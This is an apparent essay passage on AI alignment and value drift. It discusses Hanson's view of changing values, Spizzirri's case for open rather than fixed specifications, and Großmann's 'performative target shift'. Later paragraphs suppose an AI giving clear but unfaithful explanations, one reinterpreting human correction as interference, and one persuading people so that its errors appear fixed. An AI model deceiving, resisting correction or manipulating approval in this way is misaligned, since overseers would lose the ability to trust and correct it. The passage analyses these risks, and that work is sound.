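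Values might also drift without anybody losing a conflict. Suppose companies can make working copies of human brains and rent out their labour. One copy in a thousand is content to work without rest, and companies multiply that kind 10% faster each year than the others. After a century these copies make up

$$\frac{0.001 \times 1.1^{100}}{0.001 \times 1.1^{100} + 0.999} \approx 93\%$$

of the population. Bostrom has described a future of this kind, in which competition leaves nothing but ceaseless, monotonous work. In the example, no single year brings much change and nobody ever chooses the result. A slow takeoff provides a hundred years in which to object, but each generation would contain fewer people who wanted to.

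Hanson thinks such worries have little to do with AI. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”* reproduces his reply to a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Human values have always changed, he argues, and have changed faster when human power grew faster. As change speeds up, people see more of it in their lifetimes, and older generations live alongside younger, more powerful ones whose values they dislike. He calls people who would hold back growth until they could control their descendants' values "value totalitarians". He doubts they could succeed and distrusts the concentration of power they would need, but he accepts that their approach deserves consideration.

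The commenters who replied to Hanson thought the comparison with children hides a difference of scale. Human generations disagree about which gods exist or whom it is acceptable to kill, but not about whether to take the Earth apart to make computers. Children also rarely have both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents. Another commenter observed that calling a computer virus our descendant would be no reason to treat it like a child.

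These replies are convincing about an AI with alien goals, but they don't settle how to judge gradual change. Few people today care about honour as the ancient Greeks did, and hardly anyone regards this as a catastrophe. One can describe it as people changing their minds. Judging the future by a fixed set of values, such as today's, means counting every large departure from them as a loss, while letting later generations judge means accepting the tireless workers' opinion of their own lives. Most people would probably want something in between that treats the decline of honour differently from the disappearance of leisure. Since both changes are slow, they would need to explain the difference by something other than speed.

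### When the target moves

If values change, a description that is correct at startup will become wrong. Spizzirri argues that the danger is "closure", the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs. A reward function that developers freeze and then optimise is closed in this sense, unlike a law that stays open because a legislature keeps revising it.

Spizzirri's main reason is that AI systems change the world in which people use moral words. For example, developers might train an AI to be transparent when "transparent" means that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later the AI learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. Clear explanations used to be faithful too, so nobody had to say which quality "transparent" meant. Similarly, an AI might learn to act only with a user's consent, and the user might then grow so close to it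 that they agree to things they would once have refused.

Developers could limit errors by retraining the AI regularly. If the meaning of a word drifts at rate $r$ and developers retrain every $T$ months, the gap between the AI's understanding of the word and everyone else's grows to about $rT$ just before each update. If AI doubles the rate of drift, retraining twice as often keeps the gap the same. Spizzirri does not think this is enough because it "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Between updates, the AI still optimises for a fixed target. New data also records people's preferences in the old vocabulary, so it may not contain the distinction that matters.

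That last claim seems too pessimistic. Once people have learned that an AI can give clear but false explanations, they can label examples, and the new labels will distinguish those explanations from true ones. Retraining is weak against changes that nobody has noticed yet, but so is every other method. Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep the gap tolerable, and that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool that does a limited job under supervision. The concern is autonomous systems that could exploit the gap faster than developers can close it.

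For those, Spizzirri recommends an *open* specification, in which the AI keeps forming its values through contact with people, the real consequences of its actions and continuing moral discussion. It could also revise the concepts in which it understands those values. Continuously changing the network's weights would not be enough, because an AI can keep learning and still pursue a fixed objective.

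An open specification would have some of the flexibility that sbenthall expected from a slow takeoff, but it makes corrigibility harder. An AI that can revise its concept of honesty may also revise its concept of correction, and decide that some of what people call correction is interference. Spizzirri acknowledges that the AI's values could diverge from human ones, that somebody could manipulate the process, and that checking whether it is working would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. Spizzirri answers that people can observe moral development as it happens and intervene, as they do with children. But adults understand children partly because they used to be children, and they are stronger than a child for many years. People would have neither advantage with a very capable AI. Designers could keep the AI's acceptance of human correction fixed and leave its other values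 open, which seems safer but closes part of the specification.

Großmann calls the change of values over time a "dynamic" specification problem. It includes "performative target shift", Großmann's term for when an AI's actions influence the preferences by which people later judge it. For instance, years of dealing with AI systems might make people more willing to let them act on their own.

During a slower takeoff, people's views can change in ways that make an error seem to disappear. Suppose 40% of people approve of an AI's decisions. Approval may later rise to 80% because the decisions have improved, because people have grown used to them, or because the AI has persuaded people to approve. A developer who looks only at current approval can't tell these cases apart, and will conclude in each case that the correction has worked.

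A dated record of what people wanted before they used the AI would help here. sbenthall's $h$, fixed when the programmers set the objective, is such a record. It would make a poor permanent target for the reasons Spizzirri gives, but the AI could not influence it afterwards as long as people kept it out of the AI's reach. Comparing later preferences with the record would show how much people's preferences had changed, and researchers could check whether those who used the AI most had changed most. People would still have to decide which changes they welcomed, and by then the AI might have influenced that judgement too.
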